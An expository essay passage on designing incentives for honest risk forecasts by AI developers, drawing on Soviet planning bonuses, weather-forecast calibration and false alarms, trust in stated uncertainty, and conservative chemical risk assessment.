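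The Soviet reform tried to limit this by fixing the suggested targets and the rates for a whole five-year plan. Weitzman thought this made the problem much less acute, but he could not tell whether planners would leave them fixed. The rules contained vague provisions for changing targets in extraordinary situations, and officials had previously adjusted incentive schemes when some factories' bonuses got too far ahead of others'. Some factories also reportedly had trouble understanding the procedure.

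There is little evidence about what happened next. Grigoriadis says in lecture slides that the system failed in practice because planners responded to good results by raising targets, but gives no figures.

Laboratory evidence is better, but mixed. In 1991, Chow, Cooper and Haddad tested a version of the ratchet in which past performance set a minimum for the next budget. Stevens reports that this reduced slack as effectively as the truth-inducing scheme did. But the early experiments lasted only one to three periods, which gave participants little time to learn that holding back might benefit them.

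In *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2011) modelled the problem over several periods and found that workers held back their output substantially. Labour market competition nearly eliminated the effect, whether conditions favoured firms or workers. This remedy is hard to apply to regulation because a developer can't easily take its reports to a rival regulator.

An AI developer could face a similar ratchet. If it elicits a model's abilities unusually thoroughly, the regulator may expect the same effort next time and tighten the safeguards as well. The regulator could promise not to change its tests and thresholds for a few years, as Soviet planners did. But AI changes much faster than Soviet factories did, so a fixed test could soon be useless.

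### What payment does to honesty

Paying people to be honest may change how they think about honesty. After the last period, Hobson and colleagues asked their students how far they agreed, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), that it would have been unethical to set a budget well below their own forecast. Students whose pay rewarded slack padded their budgets more, yet they averaged 4.81, while those under the truth-inducing scheme averaged 3.83, close to neutral.

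Both groups agreed that the company wanted honest budgets, the truth-inducing group slightly more strongly. Hobson and colleagues concluded that people see a moral question when their interest conflicts with honesty, and that the truth-inducing scheme removes the conflict. This is plausible, but the experiment didn't show that the scheme made anybody less honest. To find that out, researchers would have to withdraw the scheme and see whether the students then padded their budgets more than people who had never been under it.

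A scored forecast would cover only part of an AI risk report. If evaluators came to think of accuracy as something they were paid for, they might take less care with the unscored parts.

Cardinaels and Yin (2013), in *Think Twice before Going for Incentives*, studied what people infer when a superior decides to pay for honesty. Forty students reported costs between 1 and 20 euros to forty others who acted as superiors. For eight rounds, the subordinates received a fixed salary and kept whatever they added to the cost. Each superior then saw the average reports of half of the subordinates and chose a contract for a new subordinate. The superior could offer either 4 euros per round or 60% of the difference between 20 euros and the reported cost. The second contract reduced the net gain from each euro of padding to 40 cents, so padding still paid more than honesty.

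Thirty-four of the forty superiors chose the incentive contract. Their subordinates were more inclined to think that others in the experiment had reported high costs, with an average rating of 6 out of 7, compared with 4.5 among those on a fixed salary. People who believed this also padded more. The contract directly reduced padding, but it also led subordinates to think that others were reporting high costs, which roughly cancelled the gain. The harm was concentrated among subordinates who had been relatively honest before.

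In a follow-up with 64 other students, a coin toss decided the contract. The type of contract then made no difference to what subordinates believed about others, which supports the idea that the superior's choice, rather than the contract itself, had influenced those beliefs in the main experiment. But only six subordinates in the main experiment had a fixed salary, so its estimates are uncertain.

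The timing of a regulator's bonus scheme may matter more than its formula. If the scheme applied to all developers from the start, they could infer little about each other from it. If the regulator introduced it after catching one company skewing its numbers, the others might conclude that everyone does it.

### Jensen's case for cutting the link

The economist Michael Jensen argued in *Paying People to Lie* (2003) that companies should stop tying pay to targets. They could still use budgets for planning, but bonuses and promotions should depend only on what people achieve.

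Under a typical bonus plan, a manager gets nothing extra until she reaches about 80% of her target. She then receives a lump sum, and the bonus grows with her results until it hits a cap at about 120%. A manager just short of the minimum has a strong incentive to reach it by almost any means. Jensen describes a heavy-equipment manufacturer that shipped unfinished machines from England to the Netherlands and completed them in a warehouse there, at great expense, so it could record the sales in time. A manager who can't reach the minimum may as well make a bad year worse by bringing forward next year's costs.

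Targets also distort forecasts, as they did in Soviet factories. In one of Jensen's examples, a regional sales chief at a drinks company predicted low demand so that he could beat the prediction. The company believed him, and the region ran out of its main product during a holiday season.

Jensen would replace such plans with a straight-line bonus, which pays the same amount for each unit of performance regardless of the target. Even a smooth bonus curve rewards managers for shifting results between years if it gets steeper. In his example, a manager who meets her budget every year earns $12,000 a year. If she shifts results so that she alternates between 80% and 120% of budget, she earns $10,000 and $20,000, an average of $15,000 for the same work.

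Jensen's evidence for the size of the problem is weaker than his account of how it arises. He admits that no good overall estimates exist, and relies mainly on a sociologist's secret records of output in a single machine shop, published in 1952. Straight-line pay still lets a manager lie about her results afterward, so the company still needs auditors. Jensen also notes that people may cheat to reach a goal even if no money depends on it.

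Jensen and Weitzman disagree about the charges for a wrong forecast in the Soviet bonus equation. Jensen would drop them and keep the first term, which pays for output. A manager would then have no reason to lie, but also no reason to forecast carefully. An AI developer rewarded this way could still test lightly and honestly report a poor guess.

Jensen's criticism of sudden jumps applies to capability thresholds. If safeguards became stricter gradually, developers would have less to gain from slightly distorting a borderline result. But some safeguards can't be introduced in small steps, and a clear threshold is easier to enforce.

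### Forecasts an AI developer could make

Weitzman thought the Soviet formula might help a government that hires a firm to build an experimental nuclear reactor. The firm knows far better than the government what the reactor will cost, and policy may depend on the answer. An AI regulator has a similar problem, but it doesn't pay developers, so it would have to reward them in another way, such as by giving more weight to the reports of a company that has forecast well.

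A developer can only be scored on something that somebody later observes.

| What the developer forecasts | How the forecast could be settled | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The score outside testers will get from the same model in six months | The testers publish their score | The score depends on the testers' skill and effort |
| The next model's score on a fixed benchmark | An outsider runs the benchmark | The developer can influence the result, and the benchmark may become too easy |
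| The date by which one of its models will cross a threshold | An outside panel decides | The verdict involves judgement |
| The model's full ability, including what no test has drawn out | Nothing settles it | Nobody can observe an ability that no test reveals |
| The probability that the model contributes to a catastrophe | Only the catastrophe settles it | Such events are too rare to score |

Outside re-tests look most promising. The developer and the testers would agree in advance on the tasks, the tools and the number of attempts. The developer might then forecast that the testers will get the model to solve 45% of the tasks, with a 10% chance of less than 30% and a 10% chance of more than 70%. A single result of 62% would prove little. But over twenty such forecasts, the result should exceed the upper figure about twice. If it did so eight times, the developer would almost certainly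 be understating its models, and the regulator could use the record to estimate by how much.

The regulator can also ask directly for a cautious forecast. If being surprised by a more capable model is nine times as bad as preparing for one that never arrives, the formula gives the 90% quantile. Asking for the median as well would show the size of the safety margin.

Someone other than the developer has to run the re-test used to score the forecast. Under the Soviet scheme, a manager whose output was running low would work harder to reach her forecast, as long as the penalty for missing it was worse for her than the extra effort. Weitzman counted this as an advantage, because it made forecasts more dependable. But a developer that ran its own re-test could make a low forecast come true by eliciting the model's abilities weakly, and so get a perfect score for a misleading report.

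The developer would also weigh the reward against everything else it wants. Suppose the Soviet manager, with rates of 1, 2 and 3, also gains 0.5 from another source for every unit she takes off her forecast. Her best forecast drops from the median to the 25% quantile. If the outside gain is 1 or more per unit, she forecasts as little as she can.

Thresholds make this worse, and a scoring rule is a poor defence against misstating a probability near one. Suppose stronger safeguards apply once a developer reports a 10% probability of danger, and the developer believes the probability is 12%. Under Brier's formula, reporting just below 10% raises its expected penalty by about 0.02 squared, or 0.0004 of the largest possible penalty. That largest penalty would have to be about 2,500 times what the developer saves on safeguards before honest reporting became the less expensive choice.

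A bonus scheme for honest forecasts may work better on people who don't share in the savings. A company could reward its evaluators for accurate forecasts and keep their pay independent of launch dates, although it would have to watch for side effects on honesty. Outside testers could also make forecasts, which would show whether the developer's numbers are consistently lower.

No such scheme works for the risks that regulators worry about most, because catastrophes are too rare to show reliably whether a forecast was accurate. Suppose ten developers each state the yearly probability that their models will cause a catastrophe, and ten years pass without one. If the true probability is 1% for each developer, the chance of this record is 37%. If it is 0.1%, the chance is 90%. The record would therefore favour the lower figure by only about two and a half to one. A regulator could ask for forecasts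 of earlier steps, such as how many novices will complete one stage of a supervised trial, but it would still have to judge for itself how often those steps lead to an attack.

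## Trust in weather warnings and official statistics

Rain, unlike catastrophe, is frequent enough to test forecasts against. Anyone who records the stated chance of rain each morning, and whether it rained that afternoon, can learn within a year or so whether the forecasts are accurate. Weather forecasts are therefore a good way to study what happens to readers' trust when they can detect inflated numbers.

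### What "20%" meant on The Weather Channel

The Weather Channel is an American broadcaster whose cable service reached more than 87 million households in the 2000s. In *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, Bickel and Kim (2008) tested whether its rain forecasts were calibrated, meaning that the stated probabilities matched how often it rained. They compared 169,163 probabilities, collected from the channel's website over 14 months, with rainfall records from 42 places across the United States.

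When the channel gave a same-day chance of rain between 40% and 90%, rain fell about as often as predicted. Its low probabilities were much less accurate. The channel gave a same-day chance of 20% on 4,930 occasions, so rain should have fallen on nearly 1,000 of them. It fell on about 270, or 5.5%. A gap that large is very unlikely to be due to luck.

The writer and forecaster Nate Silver blamed commercial incentives. In a book passage quoted by Econlib, he argues that viewers curse the forecaster when unexpected rain ruins a picnic but treat unexpected sunshine as a bonus. Bruce Rose of The Weather Channel told him that with an unbiased forecast "we'd probably be in trouble". These incentives would also explain why the bias was confined to low probabilities, since viewers who hear a 60% chance of rain already expect it.

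Bickel and Kim, who had also worked closely with Rose, suggested a more ordinary cause. The channel's forecasters edited the description of the weather rather than the probabilities, for example from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", and software then changed the probabilities as little as possible to fit the new words. Any chance of precipitation up to 29% counted as dry, so the software seems to have treated all low probabilities as nearly the same.

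Both explanations may be right, because a company whose viewers resent unexpected rain has little reason to fix a tool that overpredicts it. A regulator who notices that a developer's numbers err in one direction could similarly struggle to tell whether the cause is a motive or a clumsy procedure.

The channel also avoided forecasts of 50%, certainly on purpose. *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers* (Bickel, Floehr and Kim, 2011) reports that the channel believed users would take 50% to mean it didn't know. But rain fell only about 22% of the time in the paper's data, so a 50% forecast would have meant that rain was more than twice as likely as usual. Eight days ahead, the channel forecast 60% more often than any other probability. Its forecasts at that range were less accurate than repeating the long-run average every day would have been.

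There is little sign that viewers punished the channel. Its website had over 20 million monthly users at the time of the first study and over 41 million at the time of the second, although internet use was growing anyway and people can visit a website without trusting it. Few viewers are likely to have known about the bias, because hardly anyone keeps a record of forecasts.

The channel may have become more accurate in the meantime. In two regional tables from the later study, *TWC West* and *TWC Southeast*, rain followed 16% and 17% of its "20%" forecasts. But these forecasts were made one to nine days ahead, so the percentages aren't directly comparable with the same-day figure of 5.5%.

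### Who pays for a padded probability

Suppose a caterer is planning an outdoor lunch. She can hire a tent at cost C, or go without and lose L if it rains. Like a regulator weighing safeguards against expected harm, she should pay for protection when the probability of rain, p, is high enough that

p > C / L

Meteorologists call C/L the cost–loss ratio. The rule assumes that protection prevents all the damage. If a tent prevented only half of it, the probability would have to be twice as high to justify the caterer hiring one.

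Say the tent costs $100 and a spoiled lunch costs $1,000, which gives a ratio of 10%. On a day with a true 5% chance of rain, going without the tent costs $50 on average. If the forecaster reports 20%, the caterer hires the tent and pays $100, twice as much. Over forty such days she spends $4,000 on tents to prevent about $2,000 of damage.

The padding harms only people whose ratio lies between the true probability and the reported one. Somebody with a ratio of 2% should protect at either probability, and somebody with a ratio of 30% should do so at neither, so the padding doesn't harm them. Two users could therefore disagree about whether the forecaster is any good, and each could be right about the forecast's value for their own decisions.

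Padding does further damage when it gives the same figure to days with different chances of rain, as The Weather Channel's software may have done. Suppose half of the days forecast at 20% have a 5% chance of rain and the other half have a 20% chance. The table shows what four users would pay per day on average if each stood to lose $1,000.

| Cost of protection | User knows each day's true probability | User believes the "20%" | User has learned that "20%" means 12.5% on average |
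|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | $20 | $20 | $20 |
| $100 | $75 | $100 | $100 |
| $150 | $100 | $150 | $125 |
| $300 | $125 | $125 | $125 |

Learning the average bias saves the third user some money but doesn't help the caterer in the second row, and neither can recover what the forecaster knew about each day. Users need the probability itself, because a hedged figure that suits people with one ratio misleads people with another.

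A single AI regulator can be like several users at once, because it may make several decisions from the same estimate. It might order more tests if there is a 2% chance that a model is dangerous, require costly safeguards at 10% and block a release at 30%. A developer that pads its estimate from 5% to 20% would leave the first and last decisions unchanged but cause the regulator to require safeguards it would otherwise have judged too expensive. The developer can't choose a margin that is right for all three decisions, and it may not know the regulator's thresholds.

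### What false alarms do to trust

Overstating a danger produces more false alarms, much as lowering the threshold for a warning does. *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) tested how people respond to false alarms. Participants decided each night whether to salt a town's roads. Salting cost $1,000, and leaving the roads unsalted on a freezing night cost $5,000, so the cost–loss ratio was 20%.

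A computer program advised participants to salt whenever the chance of freezing was at least 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%, depending on their group. Within each group, some participants saw only the temperature forecast and the advice, while others also saw the probability of freezing. LeClerc's doctoral dissertation, *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (2014), describes the experiment in more detail and reports results for 354 students. The students rated their trust from 1 (not at all) to 6 (completely).

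| Program advised salting at | False alarms | Freezes missed | Total cost of following the advice | Trust, advice only | Trust, advice and probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 38 of 56 warnings | 0 | $56,000 | 2.29 | 2.38 |
| 20% | 29 of 45 | 2 | $55,000 | 2.42 | 2.83 |
| 30% | 18 of 30 | 6 | $60,000 | 2.69 | 2.77 |
| 40% | 8 of 15 | 11 | $70,000 | 2.57 | 2.94 |

The 20% threshold was the right one for these costs. Warning at 10% instead, which corresponds to padding, lowered average trust across both formats from 2.63 to 2.33, about a third of a standard deviation. Students also followed the more cautious advice less closely. This cry-wolf effect was fairly modest, given that two-thirds of the warnings were false.

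Students said they trusted the advice most at the 40% threshold, where it was worst. At that threshold, the advice missed 11 of the 18 freezes, and following it cost $15,000 more than following the best advice. Students also followed it less than the advice at 20% or 30%, so people evidently don't always give the most weight to the information they say they trust most. A developer that seldom raised an alarm might similarly earn a regulator's goodwill with reports that were a poor guide to action.

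Showing the probability worked better than reducing false alarms. Among students who received advice at the 20% threshold, those who also saw the probability followed the advice more closely and made better decisions. The average expected cost of their choices was $991 a night, compared with $1,050 for those who saw only the advice and $920 for somebody who followed it perfectly. Their trust was also higher, though this difference was only marginally significant. Raising the threshold from 20% to 30%, which reduces false alarms, had no significant effect on trust, compliance or the quality of decisions. LeClerc also objected in principle to adjusting thresholds, because it imposes someone else's risk tolerance on the person who has to decide.

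Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, found that American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 killed and injured more people in areas where a higher share of warnings were false alarms. An increase of one standard deviation in that share was associated with 12% to 29% more expected deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries. However, areas with many false alarms may differ in other ways that the analysis didn't capture. Simmons and Sutter also inferred from the casualties that people had stopped responding to warnings, but didn't measure trust itself.

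*False Alarms and Missed Events* (Ripberger, Silva and colleagues, 2015) measured trust directly in a large regional survey. Residents who thought the warning system was inaccurate had less trust in the National Weather Service, which issues the warnings, and people with less trust were less likely to say they would take shelter. Matching the answers to the agency's archives showed that residents' views of accuracy partly reflected errors they had actually experienced. The answers about taking shelter concerned a hypothetical warning, however, and people may act differently in a real one.

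*Cry Wolf Effect*, however, which draws on four surveys of 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States, concludes that fears of false alarms making the public complacent may be exaggerated. The false-alarm rates that residents perceived did not track the actual rates in their counties. If people don't know how often local warnings are wrong, a higher false-alarm rate seems less likely to erode their trust.

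Forecasters seem to have taken the danger seriously anyway. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reports that they raised the threshold for tornado warnings, and so issued fewer false alarms but missed more storms. Stating probabilities might have helped more. In two experiments in *The impact of probabilistic tornado warnings on risk perceptions and responses*, people understood the likelihood of a tornado better and trusted the warning more when it included a probability than when it only outlined an area on a map.

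### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

Organisations often leave out uncertainty because they fear looking incompetent, as The Weather Channel did when it avoided forecasting a 50% chance of rain. An AI developer might prefer one firm, padded number to an honest range for the same reason.

van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, tested this fear in five experiments with 5,780 people. In the first, 1,122 participants read a short text about British unemployment, the number of tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third group saw the estimate with a sentence saying that there was some uncertainty and that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

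On a seven-point scale, trust in the number averaged 4.52 for the bare estimate, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the sentence. The difference between the bare estimate and the range was not statistically significant. Trust in the people who wrote the figures was the same with or without the range, but slightly lower with the sentence.

Later experiments in the series gave similar results. Pooled across the four online experiments, a range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations and had no detectable effect on trust in the source. A verbal statement of uncertainty lowered trust in the number by 0.55 standard deviations and trust in the source by 0.21. One experiment used figures on migration, which divides British opinion. People who disliked immigration trusted the figures less to begin with, but reacted to the uncertainty in the same way as everyone else.

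The fifth experiment ran on the BBC News website in October 2019, in a live article about a rise in unemployment to 3.9%. Some readers saw only that figure, while others saw "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)". Among the 1,531 who answered a short survey, those shown the range found the figure less certain but had no less trust in it or in the statisticians behind it.

*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) reports a much larger replication. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, 10,519 people in 12 countries read that about 17% of infected people in their seventies needed hospital care. Adding a range of 10% to 34% lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale, and adding a verbal statement of uncertainty lowered it by 0.26. Only the verbal statement significantly lowered trust in the source.

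Kerr and colleagues also tested whether it matters that risk reports often concern the future. Their second study, with 2,309 people in Britain, compared estimates of current deaths with forecasts for the following week. The forecast was 591 deaths a day, with a range of 371 to 1,081. Even this wide range had no significant effect on trust in the number or its source.

Some evidence is less reassuring. Kerr and colleagues cite another pandemic study in which people who saw projected deaths as a range expressed less trust in scientists in general. *What Affects Perceived Trustworthiness of Online Medical Information* suggests that admitting uncertainty can make a source look more honest but less competent, so the two effects may cancel out.

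Stating uncertainty never increased trust in Kerr and colleagues' studies, but showing a probability did in the road-salting experiment. This may be because the students in that experiment made dozens of decisions and could see that the probability helped, while someone reading a news item has nothing to decide. If so, a developer shouldn't expect its first honest range to increase trust much, but trust might grow once a regulator has relied on several.

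These experiments compared bare estimates with openly uncertain ones, and they suggest that admitting uncertainty loses little trust. They don't show that padding loses a lot, because none of them gave readers a padded figure and then told them about the padding. They do give developers a reason to prefer numbers to verbal hedges, since "We cannot rule it out" is more like the sentence that reduced trust than the numerical range, which mostly didn't.

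### Official certainty

The economist Charles Manski has long criticized governments for publishing numbers with more confidence than they can justify, which he calls "incredible certitude". In *Communicating Uncertainty in Official Economic Statistics* (2015), he observes that statistical agencies commonly report figures such as national income as single numbers without a measure of error. Readers may take the figures as exact, or guess at the error and get it wrong. The error can be large relative to the estimate. Van der Bles and colleagues cite an official estimate that British unemployment had fallen by 119,000 in a year, with a margin of error of 96,000 either way.

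Sampling error of this kind is fairly easy to calculate. Manski is more concerned about errors that no standard formula covers, such as those from unanswered surveys or from early figures based on incomplete data. Similarly, AI evaluators can calculate how much a score might vary if they ran the same test again, but estimating how much ability their elicitation missed is much harder. A narrow range that covers only the variation between runs could mislead a regulator more than no range at all.

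In *Policy Analysis with Incredible Certitude* (2011), Manski discussed the Congressional Budget Office, which estimates what proposed American laws will cost. In 2010 it predicted that a major health reform would reduce federal deficits by $138 billion over ten years, and gave no range. Both parties accepted the office's estimates by convention, which had advantages for Congress. Manski worried that the parties would eventually stop doing so, and thought the office would protect its reputation better by admitting the uncertainty before a critic exposed it. His argument is reasonable, but it is a prediction about trust, and he had no experiment to support it.

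Meteorologists reached a similar view earlier. Brown's *Verification of Precipitation Forecasts* quotes Allan Murphy's 1993 judgement that ignoring uncertainty generally causes "the largest possible reduction in quality and value".

In *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty* (2020), biosecurity researcher Gregory Lewis argues that a forecaster whose best guess is 37% should say 37%, because "roughly 40%" or "fairly unlikely" throws information away. To convey uncertainty, the forecaster should add how much they would expect the figure to change with more time or evidence. Lewis calls an estimate resilient if they would expect it to change little.

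An example shows why a regulator would want both. Suppose safeguards costing $20 million would prevent a harm of $100 million, so the regulator should require them if the probability of harm exceeds 20%. Two developers each report a probability of 10%. One says another month of testing has a one-in-five chance of raising its estimate to 30%, and would otherwise lower it to 5%. The other has already tested heavily and expects its estimate to end up at either 8% or 12%.

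Without further tests, the regulator should leave both models alone and accept an expected loss of $10 million on each. For the lightly tested model, a month's delay for more tests would reduce the expected cost to $8 million, because the regulator would have a one-in-five chance of spending $20 million on safeguards and would otherwise accept an expected loss of $5 million. The extra tests are therefore worth up to $2 million. For the heavily tested model they are worth nothing, because no likely result would change the decision. The regulator could not see this difference from a report of "10%" alone, or from "somewhere between 5% and 30%", which could describe a best estimate of 6% or of 25%.

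Lewis's format would also make padding easier to spot. The possible later estimates must average out to today's figure, as they do here. A developer that reported 10% but expected further testing to lower the figure would be admitting that its best estimate was already below 10%. A regulator could check whether a developer's estimates for the same model kept drifting in one direction as evidence came in, without waiting for a catastrophe. It would need a fair number of revisions before it could read much into a pattern.

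Experience with weather forecasts suggests that fine distinctions can carry information, even when a figure such as "37%" looks too exact for a guess. CustomWeather, one of the companies that Bickel and colleagues studied, forecast rain to the nearest percentage point, and in most cases rain was more likely at a given figure than at the figure one point lower. Weather forecasters find out every day whether they were right, but AI evaluators seldom do, so the last digit of an evaluator's estimate may be mostly noise.

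### Why regulators may react differently

In the trust experiments, members of the public read one short text from a source with no obvious stake in the number. An AI regulator reads long reports from a few companies that stand to gain or lose from its decision. A wide range from a statistical office looks candid, but the same range from a developer could look like a way to avoid commitment.

Experts probably also pay more attention than the public to how wide a range is. In one of van der Bles and colleagues' experiments, people noticed that a number came with a range, but halving or doubling the range's width didn't change how uncertain they thought the number was. A regulator with statistical training would presumably ask about the width and how the developer had calculated it, and might be suspicious of a report that gave no range. If so, leaving out uncertainty would reduce a regulator's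 trust in the developer more than the public's.

Experts don't always want probabilities, however. LeClerc quotes Major General Michael Walsh of the US Army Corps of Engineers, who told a meeting of atmospheric scientists in 2013, "We need less data and more decision-level information." An official who has to defend a decision in court or before a legislature may find a single figure easier to use, even while knowing it is less informative.

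Regulators may also fear missing a disaster, as weather forecasters fear missing a storm, because the public is likely to blame them more for a disaster they failed to prevent than for an unnecessary safeguard. They might therefore welcome numbers that overstate danger, as long as they knew the numbers were biased in that direction. Some regulators of chemicals and nuclear plants require conservative estimates.

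## Conservative numbers in chemical and nuclear regulation

American regulators of chemicals and nuclear power have deliberately used pessimistic numbers for decades. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) uses methods that should rarely underestimate the cancer risk of chemicals. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) used to require reactor owners to assume the worst on many points when calculating whether the fuel would survive a burst pipe. Critics said both agencies' numbers had become too far from the truth, but only the NRC had experiments that could largely settle the argument.

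### How a cancer estimate is built

At its simplest, an EPA estimate multiplies two numbers:

lifetime cancer risk = average daily dose × potency

Potency is the extra lifetime chance of cancer for each unit of daily dose. Nobody can measure it at the low doses most people receive, because an added risk of 1 in 10,000 would be too small to detect among cancers from other causes. Assessors therefore extrapolate to low doses from laboratory animals given very high doses or from heavily exposed workers.

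*The Perils of Prudence* (Nichols and Zeckhauser, 1986) described the conservative choices the EPA made in estimating risk at the time. The EPA assumed that at low doses risk falls only in proportion to dose, although nearly all other models predicted a steeper fall. It then took the highest slope that the data didn't rule out at 95% confidence, which usually doubled or tripled the estimate. It used the most sensitive strain of animal and counted benign as well as malignant tumours. To convert doses from mice to people, it scaled by surface area instead of weight, which made the estimated risk about 13 times higher.

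The dose estimates rested on similar assumptions. For the most exposed person, they assumed a whole life spent outdoors at the most polluted spot. Belzer, a critic writing for the Cato Institute in 1991, noted that "lifetime" risk meant seventy years of continuous exposure.

Suppose well water contains 0.01 milligrams of a chemical per litre. A cautious assessor assumes that a 70-kilogram resident drinks two litres a day for 30 years of a 70-year life. The average daily dose is 0.01 × 2 × (30/70) / 70, or about 0.00012 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. With an upper-bound potency of 0.1, the risk is about 12 in a million. A typical resident might drink one litre a day and move away after nine years, and the best estimate of potency might be a third as high. The risk is then about 0.6 in a million, twenty times lower, although no single assumption changed by much more than a factor of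 three.

### How caution compounds

Nichols and Zeckhauser illustrated the same effect with a risk that is the product of five independent factors. If the assessor sets each factor at twice its expected value, the estimate is 32 times too high. They also cited a study of perchloroethylene, a dry-cleaning fluid, in which analysts tried two plausible values for each of three factors. The highest risk estimate was 35,000 times the lowest, and standard procedure would have been to use the highest.

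One can calculate how unlikely such a number is. Suppose a risk is the product of four independent, equally uncertain factors. Each is lognormal (its logarithm is normally distributed), and the assessor sets each at its 95th percentile.

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. On a normal curve, the 95th percentile lies 1.645 standard deviations above the mean. If each logarithm has a standard deviation of s, using the 95th percentile for all four factors puts the sum 6.58s above its mean.

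The uncertainty of the sum grows more slowly than that, because one factor may turn out high while another turns out low. Variances of independent quantities add, so the sum has a variance of 4s² and a standard deviation of 2s. The assessor's figure is therefore 6.58s / 2s = 3.29 standard deviations above the middle. If the sum is normally distributed, the true risk would exceed this estimate in about one case in 2,000, so an assessor who wanted 95% confidence at each step has ended up at about the 99.95th percentile.

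The table shows how far the numbers diverge if each factor's 95th percentile is five times its median. It gives all risks as multiples of the median risk.

| Number of factors | All factors at their 95th percentile | True 95th percentile of the risk | Expected risk | Chance that the risk is above the cautious estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 1.6 | 5% |
| 2 | 25 | 9.7 | 2.6 | 1% |
| 3 | 125 | 16 | 4.2 | 0.2% |
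| 4 | 625 | 25 | 6.8 | 0.05% |

In real estimates, caution usually compounds less than this. In a cancer estimate, potency tends to be much more uncertain than the other factors. If one factor is five times as uncertain as each of the other three, the product of the four 95th-percentile values falls at about the 99.4th percentile of the risk. If the factors all rise and fall together, that product falls at the 95th. The assessor can also be cautious about only some factors. If all four are equally uncertain, setting two at their 95th percentile and two at their median puts the product exactly at the 95th percentile of the risk.

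### The quarrel over cautious estimates

Nichols and Zeckhauser thought cautious estimates made regulation too expensive, but they were more worried that the exaggeration differs from one risk to the next. Suppose substance A is twice as dangerous as substance B. If assessors overstate A's risk twofold and B's tenfold, B will look two and a half times as dangerous as A. A regulator might then ban B, and people might switch to A.

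Applying the same rules to every chemical doesn't prevent this. If assessors always use the most sensitive species, the bias grows with the number of species tested, so a well-studied chemical tends to look more toxic than an equally toxic one tested on fewer species. If all the species are equally sensitive and random error in each test is typically a factor of three in either direction, the highest of two toxicity estimates will typically be about 1.9 times too high, and the highest of six about four times too high.

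Nichols and Zeckhauser's main real-world example is the EPA's 1985 decision to cut lead in petrol. Opponents argued that the change would increase emissions of benzene, which causes cancer. The benzene estimate extrapolated from workers' exposures down to levels more than 1,000 times lower and applied the result to the whole population. The lead estimate counted only harm seen at or near current exposures, and its figure for adult deaths left out women, non-white men, and white men younger than 40 or older than 59. Comparing the two estimates could have blocked a rule that might have prevented 5,000 deaths a year. The comparison didn't block the rule, because even the inflated benzene figure was small, so the case shows only how cautious estimates could misdirect regulation. Nichols and Zeckhauser called it an open question whether such estimates raise or lower overall risk.

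They also predicted that as officials realise that assessors always overstate risks, some will discount the estimates and rely more on what an industry can afford or on short-term political pressure. At the time, they wrote, most officials knew that the cancer figures were upper bounds, but far fewer knew how many upward adjustments had gone into them. They gave no measurements of how much officials discounted the figures. Still, a regulator reading a padded AI report is in the same position as officials who know that a number is too high but don't know by how much.

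As a remedy, Nichols and Zeckhauser proposed that scientists give each plausible estimate a probability and that officials act on the weighted average. If there is a 90% chance that a risk is 1 in 100,000 and a 10% chance that it is 1 in 10,000, the expected risk is 1.9 in 100,000, about a fifth of the cautious figure but nearly twice the most likely one. The cost–loss rule also uses this expected risk. A society that dreads deaths from cancer more than other deaths could give them extra weight in its decisions without overstating how often they happen.

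Adam Finkel, a risk analyst who later directed health standards at the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration, answered the critics in *Has Risk Assessment Become Too Conservative* (Resources), *Is Risk Assessment Really Too Conservative?*, and *Who's Exaggerating?* (Discover, in the 1990s). He argued that the critics listed only the assumptions that raised risk estimates and left out those that lowered them. Assessors usually ignored interactions between chemicals, treated untested chemicals as harmless, and assumed everyone was equally susceptible to a carcinogen. An estimate that looks extreme for an average person may be about right for someone unusually sensitive.

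According to Resources, every re-evaluation of a chemical proposed by the late 1980s had lowered its estimated risk, generally about tenfold. The most noteworthy were those of methylene chloride, arsenic and dioxin. These consistent reductions suggest that the earlier figures were too high, as upper bounds should be, but they could also mean that industry had paid mainly for studies of chemicals it expected to clear. A 1988 comparison of 23 chemicals found that potency in animals matched potency in people fairly well, which suggests that animal tests give a usable ranking even if the absolute numbers are uncertain.

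The arithmetic also supports Finkel when uncertainty is very large. A small chance of a very high value pulls up the average of a lognormal quantity, and the average exceeds the 95th percentile once that percentile is more than about 220 times the median. Nichols and Zeckhauser said that the EPA's usual model often gave results hundreds or thousands of times higher than the alternatives. With uncertainty that wide, their expected-value approach might produce a more cautious number than the upper bound they wanted to replace.

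### What the National Academies advised

The US National Academies, which advise the government on science, addressed the dispute in 1994 in *Science and Judgment in Risk Assessment*. The report recommended that the EPA keep its default assumptions but state them openly, explain the reasons for each, and say what evidence would justify departing from it. It also recommended that the agency quantify uncertainty and keep it separate from real differences between people. The committee could not agree on how cautious the defaults should be, and it printed two opposing essays as appendices, one of them by Finkel.

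A second report, *Science and Decisions* (2009), advised the EPA to plan each assessment around the decision it would inform and to do only as much uncertainty analysis as that decision needed. It also agreed with Finkel about sensitive people, and suggested assuming by default that someone at the 95th percentile of sensitivity is 25 times as sensitive to a carcinogen as the median person. If sensitivity is lognormal, the average risk is 6.8 times the median person's, so an estimate based on the median person would be too low even for the population as a whole.

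The EPA's 2005 cancer guidelines are still quite cautious. Assessors first look for evidence of how a chemical causes cancer. If they find none, they draw a straight line to zero from the lower confidence limit on a dose that measurably increases tumours. Converting from mice to people now multiplies the estimate by about seven instead of 13. For chemicals that cause cancer by damaging DNA, the agency multiplies the potency by ten for exposure before the age of two and by three for exposure from two until 16.

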